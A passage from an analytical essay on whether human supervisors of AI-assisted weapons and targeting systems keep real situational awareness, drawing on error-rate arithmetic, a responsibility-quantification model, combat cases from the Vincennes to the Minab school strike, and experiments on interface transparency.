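| None | 10 | 0 | 10.0% |
| Careful | 2 | 9 | 2.4% |
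| Hurried | 7 | 3 | 7.4% |
| Random | 7 | 27 | 10.0% |

The hurried reviewer and the random reviewer each catch three in ten errors, but only the hurried one increases the share of attacks aimed at lawful targets. This is because the random one also rejects 27 lawful targets, which the army may well replace with others from the same software. Reporting only how many errors reviewers caught therefore does not show that they can tell civilians from combatants.

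Now suppose the software improves, so that ten of 1,000 nominated targets are civilian and 990 are lawful. If the careful reviewer is as skilled as before, she stops eight of the ten civilian targets and wrongly rejects 99 lawful ones.

Eight of the supervisor's 17 rejections (47%) were right with the old software, compared with eight of 107 (7.5%) with the new. Her eyesight and judgment are unchanged, but her commander sees that more than nine in ten of her rejections are now wrong. She may come to doubt herself, or her commander may press her to reject less often.

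A chance of about one in thirteen that a truck carries farm workers could reasonably count as doubt under Protocol I, so the reviewer is not legally required to be right more often than not. But a reviewer in her position could easily start to defer to the software. If she then catches only three errors in ten, she lets through seven civilian targets out of 1,000.

That is still fewer than the 20 out of 1,000 that would have got through with the old software and the careful reviewer. Better software can therefore make each attack safer even if it makes the reviewer less careful. But if the army responds by nominating three times as many targets, 21 civilian targets would get through, one more than before.

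Rare errors are also harder to learn to catch. A reviewer who checks 40 targets a day would see four errors a day if one target in ten were civilian, but only one every 25 days if one in 1,000 were. She might never find out that she had approved an error.

### How much the person adds

A reviewer who approves every attack has no effect on which attacks happen, even though her name is on all of them. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018), industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to an outcome beyond what the machine contributes. Their main example is an autonomous weapon.

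Their model relies on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 0 when an outcome is certain and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely. In general, it is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each one. For a weapon that labels objects and leaves the final decision to a person, the formula is:

responsibility = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the outcome, whether an attack takes place, and Y is the software's label. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who does not know the label, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they do. The result is 1 if the label gives no clue to what the person will do, and 0 if it is enough to predict every decision.

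Suppose the software labels 100 trucks hostile and 100 civilian, and the supervisor approves attacks on all the trucks labelled hostile and no others. An observer who does not know a truck's label can only give it an even chance of being destroyed, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the observer knows the label, the outcome is certain, so H(Z | Y) is 0. The supervisor's measured responsibility is therefore 0 ÷ 1 = 0, even though she approved 100 attacks.

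If she stops just one of the 100 attacks, her responsibility rises to about 4%. (The calculation has to include the trucks that the software labelled civilian. If it covered only the 100 labelled hostile, a supervisor who approved all of them would leave no uncertainty about the outcome, and the formula would divide zero by zero.)

This is causal responsibility, which Douer and Meyer distinguish from moral and legal responsibility. A score of zero would not excuse an officer who had a duty to check and did not. But Douer and Meyer warn that the law may fully blame a person for an outcome that the person barely influenced, and for this reason they think demands to keep a human "in the loop" can be misleading.

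They then calculate how much an ideal supervisor would contribute. This supervisor is perfectly rational, knows how good the software is, sees different evidence than the software does, and attaches the same values to hits and mistakes. In their main example, one object in five is a real target. The result depends mostly on how well the software tells targets from other objects compared with the supervisor. If the software does this more than twice as well, the supervisor's responsibility falls below 20%, and if more than three times as well, it is close to zero. The score is low because a rational supervisor defers to much more accurate software, not because the supervisor is lazy.

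The supervisor's share of responsibility rises again if the software was designed around different priorities from the supervisor's. It can reach 40 to 50% when the software is three times as good as the supervisor but applies a very different standard of caution. A supervisor who cares much more than the designers about sparing civilians would therefore overrule the software more often and have more influence on the outcome.

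A supervisor can have more influence without making better decisions. If the software in the example of the 100 nominated targets also passed over another 100 objects, which nobody attacked, the formula gives the hurried reviewer 16%, the careful one 34% and the random one 47%. The random reviewer never looked at a target but scores highest, because nobody can predict random decisions from the software's labels. A supervisor who studied every truck and found that flawless software was right each time would score zero. The measure can expose an approval that changes nothing, but someone still has to count the mistakes to find out whether a supervisor's changes were for the better.

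The model also does not include time. Douer and Meyer find that approving attacks and vetoing them can give a person the same responsibility, because in both cases the person makes the final decision. That is true only if the person reviews each target before the countdown ends.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports experiments in which people's actual contributions mostly came close to the model's predictions, and people judged their own contributions fairly accurately. Supervisors may therefore realise when they contribute little. Douer and Meyer expect that such people could lose motivation, or interfere too much in order to feel involved.

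Their analysis suggests giving the supervisor evidence that the software lacks, such as a telephone line to the village. If both have only the same video, the supervisor will be able to add less and less as the software improves.

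## What supervisors knew in combat

Supervisors may have evidence that the software lacks, but it can help only if they take it in. In July 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an airliner even though their own consoles showed correct information about it. In that case and in most of the combat cases since, the machine only supported a human decision. The exceptions are a Patriot battery that fired by itself and Ukrainian drones that finish attacks a person has started.

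### An airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

The USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats on 3 July 1988 when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar, displays them to the crew and guides missiles. Aegis has a mode in which it can fire without human approval, but that morning Captain Will Rogers authorised the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on the airliner.

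Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, compared the crew's memories with the system's recordings. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily and its transponder (the device that answers a radar with an identifying code) sending a civilian code. But crew members had told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter, and some had reported it descending and speeding up towards the ship.

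The inquiry traced the wrong identification partly to one operator, who had set his equipment to read transponder codes near the airport and apparently did not move the setting as the airliner flew away. He may therefore have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. After someone said "F-14", others interpreted later data to fit that identification. Fogarty's team thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain acknowledged him, but the attack went ahead.

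The displays made the mistake about altitude easier to make. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so operators had to read its altitude on a small display and compare it with the previous reading. Some later analysts say that the airliner's track number had changed and that its old number then belonged to a descending aircraft. An operator who entered the old number would have seen that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

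The inquiry estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. That is 22 times as long as the countdown over the farmland, but he was directing a gun battle from a ship that was turning hard. The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft from some miles away, and its captain, David Carlson, judged that it was no threat. So at least a crew that wasn't in a fight could interpret the data correctly.

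The Navy was investigating its own ship, which is a reason to treat its findings with caution. Admiral William Crowe, who had approved the findings as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not acknowledge until 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. The ship's location affects how much of the time pressure the Navy had caused itself, but it does not change what the recordings show about the airliner.

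### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

The crew of the Vincennes erred even though the machine was right, whereas with Patriot, an American air-defence system, the machine made the first mistake. Patriot's software classifies whatever its radar tracks and then, depending on the mode, either recommends an attack or carries one out.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery tracked a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the jet seemed to be heading towards the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in what they believed was self-defence and killed both airmen.

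A British board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered types used all over the world, and nobody had narrowed them to what Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's transponder was probably not working. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little information about who was flying where, and the person who decided to fire had almost nothing to check the software's classification against. The crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and had done little to prepare them for false alarms.

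On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. This time the software had falsely detected a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. The crew followed an order to make the launchers ready, and the system fired. If that account is right, the attack was autonomous, because nobody had decided to shoot at that target, although people had chosen the mode and readied the launchers. The crew needed to know what their own weapon would do next, which is a separate part of situational awareness from recognising aircraft.

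In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, published a review of Patriot's performance. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and that air-defence units did not share a common picture of the sky. It also criticised the army for running Patriot largely automatically and training operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up. But the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. The board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles.

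With those numbers, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false threats alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. Patriot batteries actually fired at eleven targets, of which nine were missiles and two were friendly aircraft.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns for the army and later described them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The general who commanded the army's air-defence school had asked him how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are bad at this job and that the army had made it harder. Designers had automated whatever they could, which left the crew to monitor a process they no longer performed. The army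 then assumed that automation reduced the expertise needed at the console. Crews practised fixed drills, which taught them the steps of an engagement but not how to recognise a doubtful track.

According to Hawley, tests had revealed the problem of misclassified tracks years before the war. The testers therefore knew of a weakness that the lieutenant, who had one minute to decide, did not know about. This is a good argument for judgment before launch, since no supervisor could have discovered the software's weaknesses during an engagement. It is also a reason not to rely on such judgment alone, because the army had years to act on the results and still sent the system to war with the problem unfixed.

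### Lavender in Gaza

Air-defence crews have little time because missiles are fast, but Israeli intelligence officers said that in Gaza, reviewers were rushed because the army wanted more targets.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published the claims of six officers in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner Local Call. They described Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point it listed as many as 37,000 men as suspected members. If the officers' description is accurate, Lavender was a decision-support system, because people approved the names and other people dropped the bombs.

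One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. Abraham's sources said the main check was that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. That check catches a mistake only when the target is a woman, so it would miss most of the mistakes officers described. They said Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil-defence workers, men who shared a name or nickname with a militant, and men using a phone that had once belonged to one.

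The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of names by hand, found that about 90% were correct, and then approved the system for wide use. If the same rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men would have had no real link to the groups. This estimate is rough because the length of the list depended on how strong a resemblance the army required, and the error rate probably changed with it. Even a correct link to Hamas does not make someone a lawful target, since the organisation also ran Gaza's civil government.

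Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes one person about 206 hours. At 15 minutes each it takes 9,250 hours, which 20 analysts working eight-hour shifts could finish in about two months. The army did not need to approve every name at once, so properly reviewing each one before an attack looks feasible. On the officers' account, then, the 20 seconds came from a decision about how much effort a junior militant's file was worth. One officer who defended the system similarly said that in wartime "you're willing to take the margin of error".

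Strikes could also kill the wrong people when the target had been correctly identified. According to Abraham's sources, a second tool alerted the army when a marked man entered his family home, but the strike might come hours later. One officer described bombing houses and learning afterwards that the target had not been there. The sources also said that the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant. Better awareness would not have saved those civilians, because the officers approving the strike expected them to die.

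The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

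The two accounts conflict on what the system was for, but less on the speed of review, because an analyst under pressure can spend 20 seconds on a target even when a directive requires an independent examination. The similar first-hand testimony of six insiders is substantial evidence. However, they spoke anonymously, and no public inquiry appears to have checked their statements against the military's records, so the review times and the error rate remain unconfirmed.

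More is on the record about a related system called the Gospel, which suggests buildings and other sites to an analyst. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said it produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before. A review of that war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, noted that the Gospel had data on what counted as a target but not on what didn't, because analysts had discarded the intelligence on sites they had examined and rejected. A system trained without rejected cases has little chance to learn what a non-target looks like, and the analyst who receives its suggestions may not know about this weakness.

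### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force.

American planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose and manage targets. According to an essay in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, Maven ran Anthropic's AI model Claude and helped to generate and prioritise targets in the war. This was also decision support, since people approved the target and sent the missiles to it.

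The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong, drawing on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They described an accumulation of smaller failures rather than a single catastrophic decision. The military had identified the site as a Guards facility years before and never corrected the entry. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had a separate entrance, and that by 2018 it had a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. An image from 1 December 2025, described in Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), shows people in front of the school.

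At least one analyst on the American side noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but noted them in a system that was not connected to the main database that targeting staff use. The database's outdated entry went into Maven with the other candidates, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day.

The officials blamed the use of AI as one factor among several. They said that some staff at Central Command, which conducted the attack, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The officials and Palantir may both be right, since the software could have worked as intended while staff relied on it for a check it does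 not perform.

The same gap between what people could understand and what they did understand appeared in the UN experts' drafting, when "are understood" became "can be understood". Central Command staff presumably could have found out what Maven did not check, but according to the officials, some of them were mistaken about this and nobody corrected them in time.

Other causes had little to do with software. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used Maven to do much of the work on target lists in several minutes, when it had taken hours in earlier wars. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm reduction teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine.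 They were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have exposed the error.

The essay in War on the Rocks divides a day by 1,000 strikes to get roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. That figure is the average gap between strikes, not the time anyone spent on a target, because many people work at once and they prepared some of the targets long before the war. For Minab, the nine years or so between the building of the walls and the attack matter more. A supervisor with an extra hour on the last day might have looked at a recent picture, but the army would not have needed that hour if it had kept its database up to date.

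The best published findings come from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported on 17 September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike, and that the attack was indiscriminate and amounted to a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found no evidence of military use of the school. The mission said the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. It thought this went beyond negligence, because the attackers had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

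The mission and the officials agree that nobody properly verified the building, but they differ on what the attackers knew. A report that a commander was present is a different kind of mistake from an outdated database entry, though both could have contributed. The officials describe people who did not realise they were attacking a school, while the mission describes an attacker who knew of the risk and went ahead. This difference may depend partly on whose knowledge counts, since the analyst in 2019 knew that the site had changed and the officer who approved the missiles perhaps did not.

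The Pentagon does not appear to have published its own findings as of late November 2026. The officials said that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources who said that senior officials meant to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing. Until the report is published, the claim that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike rests on the accounts of anonymous officials. The evidence that outdated intelligence was a cause is firmer, because US officials have acknowledged the problem and the satellite images are public.

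### Approval as control

On 16 September 2026, when many in Washington were thinking about Minab, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions. Critics at the hearing warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

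The Minab strike supports the witnesses' conclusion, but speed is only part of the reason. American targets traditionally pass through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If six reviewers each independently caught half of all errors, all six would miss an error less than 2% of the time (0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%). But if all six start from the same database entry and nobody checks other sources, the sixth is no more likely to find the error than the first. The lawyer can correctly advise that a Guards facility is a military objective, and the commander can correctly judge such a facility important, without either learning that the building is actually a school.

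Six approvals may even make errors more likely if each person assumes that someone else has checked the facts. Some staff apparently assumed that Maven had done so. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these had already caught some anomalies, which is encouraging but also suggests that the Minab entry was not the only bad one.

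*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison is fair if it concerns people trusting a machine's output, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that a machine had picked the school and attacked it.

### Maven in Syria and Somalia

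An earlier case involving Maven closely resembles that of the pickup on the farm road. One night in 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Three farm labourers were driving nearby after a day's work at an olive press. Most of the American surveillance was trained on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven's image-recognition software detected the vehicle after human observers had missed it. The ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm.

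If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody established who was inside. The software improved the commander's perception, the first of Endsley's levels, but not his comprehension of what he was attacking. The men might have driven home if the software had been worse. However, the US military rejected Barakat's claim and has never released the results of a second review. It is not public how long the commander had to decide or what else he could see. This was also a case of decision support, because people decided to attack.

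Shabibi's larger argument concerns Somalia, where Maven arrived at an American special forces base in December 2017, as the journalist Katrina Manson revealed in her book *Project Maven*. Airwars, which published Shabibi's analysis in November 2026, said in the headline that the introduction of AI "saw increased civilian harm". Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm.

The headline describes a sequence of events, which doesn't establish a cause. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is still classified, so nobody outside the military can compare those strikes with the others. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and US forces went on to strike much more often. More strikes can mean more harmful strikes even if the software makes no difference. If one strike in ten harms civilians, with or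 without Maven, an army that goes from 20 strikes a year to 50 will go from two harmful strikes to five.

Maven could still have contributed by making more strikes possible. If it found targets that analysts would have missed, as it did in Barisha, some of the extra attacks resulted from its use. But an army that wanted more strikes and had looser rules might have carried them out anyway. One of the people who introduced Maven told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars at the time, which suggests that the permissive conditions might explain both the early use of the software and the harm.

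The finding that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm is sounder, and it matters because supporters of such systems often promise a reduction. It does not show that Maven failed to reduce harm, since the secrecy would hide a reduction as well as an increase. To settle the question, the Pentagon would have to disclose which strikes used Maven, and researchers would have to compare them with similar strikes carried out without it under the same rules.

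### Ukrainian drones that lose their link

Supervisors of small attack drones in Ukraine often start with a good view and then lose it. The pilot steers by video from the drone's camera. Jamming can cut the video, and so can hills, trees and buildings, which block the radio signal as the drone descends. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot needs it to hit the target.

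Ukrainian companies responded with small onboard computers that take over for this final stretch. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen. The software stores what the marked patch of the image looks like, searches for it in each new frame, and steers to keep it in the centre of the view. If the link fails, the drone keeps flying toward the target. Kateryna Bondar (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, an army would need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten.

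These drones are not fully autonomous weapons, because a person still chooses the target. They would probably fall outside the UN text's description, as the chair reads it, since the pilot picks out a specific object. Telling military targets from civilian ones still depends on the pilot, unlike in the unconfirmed test that Small Wars Journal reported in 2026.

Once the link drops, the pilot can no longer cancel the attack. A drone that loses its link 500 metres from the target and flies at 90 kilometres an hour will hit 20 seconds later. In that time a soldier might raise his hands, or a civilian car might pull up beside the target. The software might also lose its lock when something passes in front of the target and settle on a similar object nearby. Twenty seconds is short compared with a shell's flight, and the pilot saw the target just before, so under the law this looks more like firing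 a missile than sending a weapon to search for targets. The interval grows with distance. If the software took control five kilometres from the target, the drone would fly unsupervised for 200 seconds at the same speed.

Both sides also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video that radio jamming cannot block. The fibre limits where the drone can go, and it may snag. Where such a drone would work as well as the alternatives, the duty to take care in choosing the means of attack seems to favour it, because the pilot can watch and steer until the last moment.

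There is apparently no public count of how often drones with final guidance hit the wrong target. There is strong evidence, though, that a clear view of the target does not by itself protect civilians. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian drone units in the Kherson region had killed almost 150 civilians, and that the killings amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. The pilots could see on live video whom they were attacking. Situational awareness lets operators who want to comply with the law distinguish civilians from combatants, but it also makes deliberate attacks on civilians easier.

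### What the cases show together

The table compares the cases in which people were trying, or say they were trying, to hit a lawful target. The entries for Gaza and Barisha rest on contested accounts.

| Case | Autonomous attack? | Time available | What the people deciding lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | No | 3 minutes 40 seconds | A correct reading of data on their own screens |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | No | About 1 minute | A link to others who knew what was flying |
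| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Yes, by Scharre's account | No decision on this target | Knowledge of what the weapon would do once ready |
| Barisha, 2019 | No | Not public | Knowledge of who was in the vehicle |
| Lavender, from 2023 | No | About 20 seconds, as claimed | Evidence independent of the software |
| Minab, 2026 | No | Minutes for much of the list work | An analyst's note from 2019 |
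| Ukrainian drones after losing the link | Final guidance only | Often seconds | Any view of the target |

In at least three of these cases, the attacking side had the information that would have prevented the deaths. Aegis had recorded the airliner's climb, other coalition units knew that the Tornado was flying home, and an analyst had noted the changes at Minab. Getting that information to the person who decides seems to matter as much as giving them more time to think. The two are connected, because a crew with only one minute to decide has no time to call anyone.

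Failures of this kind also happen without machines. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes commanding an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was close, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He trusted these sources because they agreed and gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software which flagged contradictions might have helped him, though he opposes letting it make the decision. His case is a reason not to assume that the machine caused every error in which one was involved.

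These cases provide much less evidence about autonomous weapons than their number suggests. Only the loss of the F/A-18 was plausibly an autonomous attack, and it involved an air-defence system firing at what it had classified as a missile. None of the inquiries concerns a weapon that searched for trucks or people on the ground while a supervisor held a veto. Applying these cases to the farmland scene means assuming that people who approve targets badly would be no better at vetoing them. The experiments suggest this is likely, but no publicly known combat case has tested it.

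The record also leaves out most of what supervisors do well. Inquiries begin after somebody has died, and when a supervisor stops a wrong attack, often nobody outside the room hears about it. Suppose supervisors in one army catch 90 of every 100 wrong identifications, and supervisors in another catch ten. Investigators who look only at the wrong attacks that went ahead will find that the supervisor failed every time in both armies, so they cannot tell which army has the better supervisors, however many inquiries they conduct.

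Cases in which people caught a machine's error occasionally become public. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer's warning of American nuclear missiles was false, but the public learned of this only in the 1990s. In September 2026, CNN reported that a US military intelligence report written partly with AI had wrongly stated that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air to intercept the ship, but officers still had time for further checks, which exposed the mistake. It is not known how many similar cases remain secret.

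Even among the failures, some get much more attention than others. Investigators had recordings from the Vincennes and the full cooperation of two allied governments in the Tornado case. Barakat had to rely on journalists, and Maven's part in the attack on him stayed hidden for seven years. If armies and their allies investigate the deaths of their own people most thoroughly, the best evidence will come from air defence, where the targets are aircraft and the machine keeps a record, and the worst from strikes on people in cars and houses, where it is hardest to tell civilians from combatants.

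Armies could correct some of this by recording every rejected target and whatever they later learned about it. Commanders would then know how often supervisors had been right to reject a target. They have an obvious reason to want this information, but perhaps less reason to publish it.

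## Whether interfaces, training and operating limits restore awareness

A clearer display might have saved the passengers of Iran Air Flight 655. The Vincennes had recorded the airliner's altitude, but the ship's large screens did not show whether the plane was climbing. A better screen would not have revealed the school to the officer who approved the Minab strike, because the analyst's note was in a system that did not feed the target database. A remedy works only if it supplies what the supervisor lacks. Better interfaces, tasks and training are meant to give supervisors more of the knowledge they need, while limits on where, when and how often a weapon may attack reduce how much they need.

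### Displays that show the machine's reasoning

An interface is called transparent if it lets an operator see what a machine is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out the most widely used design, which has three levels modelled on Endsley's. At the lowest level, the supervisor of the drone over the farmland would see that it is tracking the pickup and will fire in ten seconds. The next level adds the reasoning, for example that the label "hostile" is based mostly on the shape under the tarpaulin. The highest adds a forecast, such as where the truck will be when the missile lands and how uncertain that is.

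Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) summarised their own experiments in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* and reported that people consistently performed better as the machines became more transparent. Results were more mixed in a wider review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), which covered 17 experiments, about half of them on military tasks. Nine measured situational awareness, of which some found an improvement and others found none. Workload rose in only two experiments, so the extra information rarely overwhelmed people.

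The benefits were clearest when people were judging a machine's proposals or could take over from it, and weaker when they only monitored it. In one experiment, participants watched a robot soldier move with its squad while also looking out for threats nearby. The review found little evidence that a more transparent robot helped them spot those threats. In another, licensed nuclear operators had extra displays showing what the plant's automation was doing. Their awareness did not improve, and they detected fewer abnormal changes in the plant. A supervisor studying an explanation of the red box may similarly have less attention for the child on the bicycle.

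The most useful measurement for this distinction is how often people reject wrong advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) measured this with 131 students, who chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept or reject its recommendation. In half the missions, the display also showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which factors, such as rain, it had used.

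| | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Transparency made people faster and more willing to accept good advice, but it barely helped them catch bad advice. Students who had the software's chart still followed 27% of the wrong recommendations, even though the evidence of each mistake was on the screen. For example, if the software had not accounted for the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart.

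*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of the group's experiments on this kind of task and found the same pattern, along with a stronger tendency to agree with the software. It also cites earlier work in which transparency did not offset the harm done by high time pressure, a discouraging result for operators facing a ten-second countdown. More encouragingly, the 2024 paper reports that in an earlier experiment transparency did help people reject wrong advice when the software was less reliable. Participants may have checked the explanation because they expected to find mistakes in it.

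Displays can also show the software's confidence in its advice. About half of the students in the 2024 experiment saw whether the software was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). This had no overall effect on accuracy. Students rejected 74% of the wrong advice when the software was somewhat confident, but 64% when it was highly confident. Trusting confident advice more was sensible, since it was usually right, but it would have put people at greater risk if they were in a truck that the software had confidently mislabelled. Real software may also be confident and wrong much more often than its designers believe.

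Letting people choose when to see explanations did not help them make better use of the advice either. In two experiments, Tatasciore, Bennett and their colleagues let students choose a fuller display, with explanations, for each mission. The students chose it 41% of the time, mostly for missions they thought difficult. Labelling a mission "high risk" did not make them choose it more often, although mistakes on those missions cost them more of their bonus.

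Transparency therefore helps supervisors with comprehension and projection, but mostly of the machine. A transparent interface can show that the software is relying on a tarpaulin without showing what is under the tarpaulin.

### Catching up after an interruption

Supervisors also lose track of events when they look away. While a supervisor spends a minute on another drone, men in a pickup may stop at a farm and load a pipe. When the supervisor returns, only a truck with a long shape in the back is visible.

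In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2006), Stacey Scott, Mary Cummings and colleagues gave people supervising several simulated drones a timeline of important events and a way to replay what they had missed during an interruption. They found that the aids could help people recover, though the benefit depended on how complicated the situation was when they returned. A year earlier, Mark St. John and colleagues had found that, for people monitoring a simulated airspace, a simple list of changes worked much better than replay, whose appeal they called "beguiling".

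Time probably explains part of the difference. Replaying one missed minute at ten times speed takes six seconds, which would leave the supervisor four seconds of the countdown. Reading "stopped at farm, loaded pipe" takes about two seconds. But somebody has to decide which events go on the list, and software that could recognise men loading an irrigation pipe might not have labelled the truck hostile. The aid restores perception of events that the software can detect, but does little for comprehension when the software has misclassified them.

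A warning before the interruption ends may help too. Experiments reviewed by Hinss and colleagues found that people responded faster after switching tasks if they had time to prepare, although preparing and responding together took longer. A drone could alert its supervisor when it first detects a vehicle and start the countdown only once the supervisor has turned to that screen.

### Automation that adapts to the supervisor

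If too much and too little work both harm attention, a system might monitor the supervisor's mental state and adjust to it. Researchers try to estimate this state from brain activity, eye movements or heart rate. The system can then simplify the display, change how it presents an alert, or take over some tasks. Hinss and colleagues favour this over letting people adjust the system themselves, because tired people may misjudge how tired they are. They also note that relatively little research has tested it on operators who work for long periods.

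The Canadian defence scientist Midwood (2026) writes in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* that adaptive automation may keep workload manageable but can also reduce situational awareness, or change the machine's behaviour when the pilot doesn't expect it. Physiological measurements vary a lot between people and often work less well outside the laboratory. A fast heartbeat could mean that a supervisor is overloaded, is frightened or has had caffeine. Midwood proposes that the system should only keep monitoring or ask for confirmation when the evidence is weak, and should recommend taking over tasks only when the evidence is strong and the consequences are severe. The paper is a research proposal, so it does not show that this approach works.

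For an armed drone, the system's response to a supervisor's overload matters more than how well it detects the overload. If it lets the drones attack with less supervision, it removes human judgment when the scene is most confusing. If it makes them hold fire until the supervisor has caught up, a false reading means the army misses an opportunity to attack rather than killing two farm workers. An army could get much of that benefit without sensors by having the drones wait whenever several targets appear at once.

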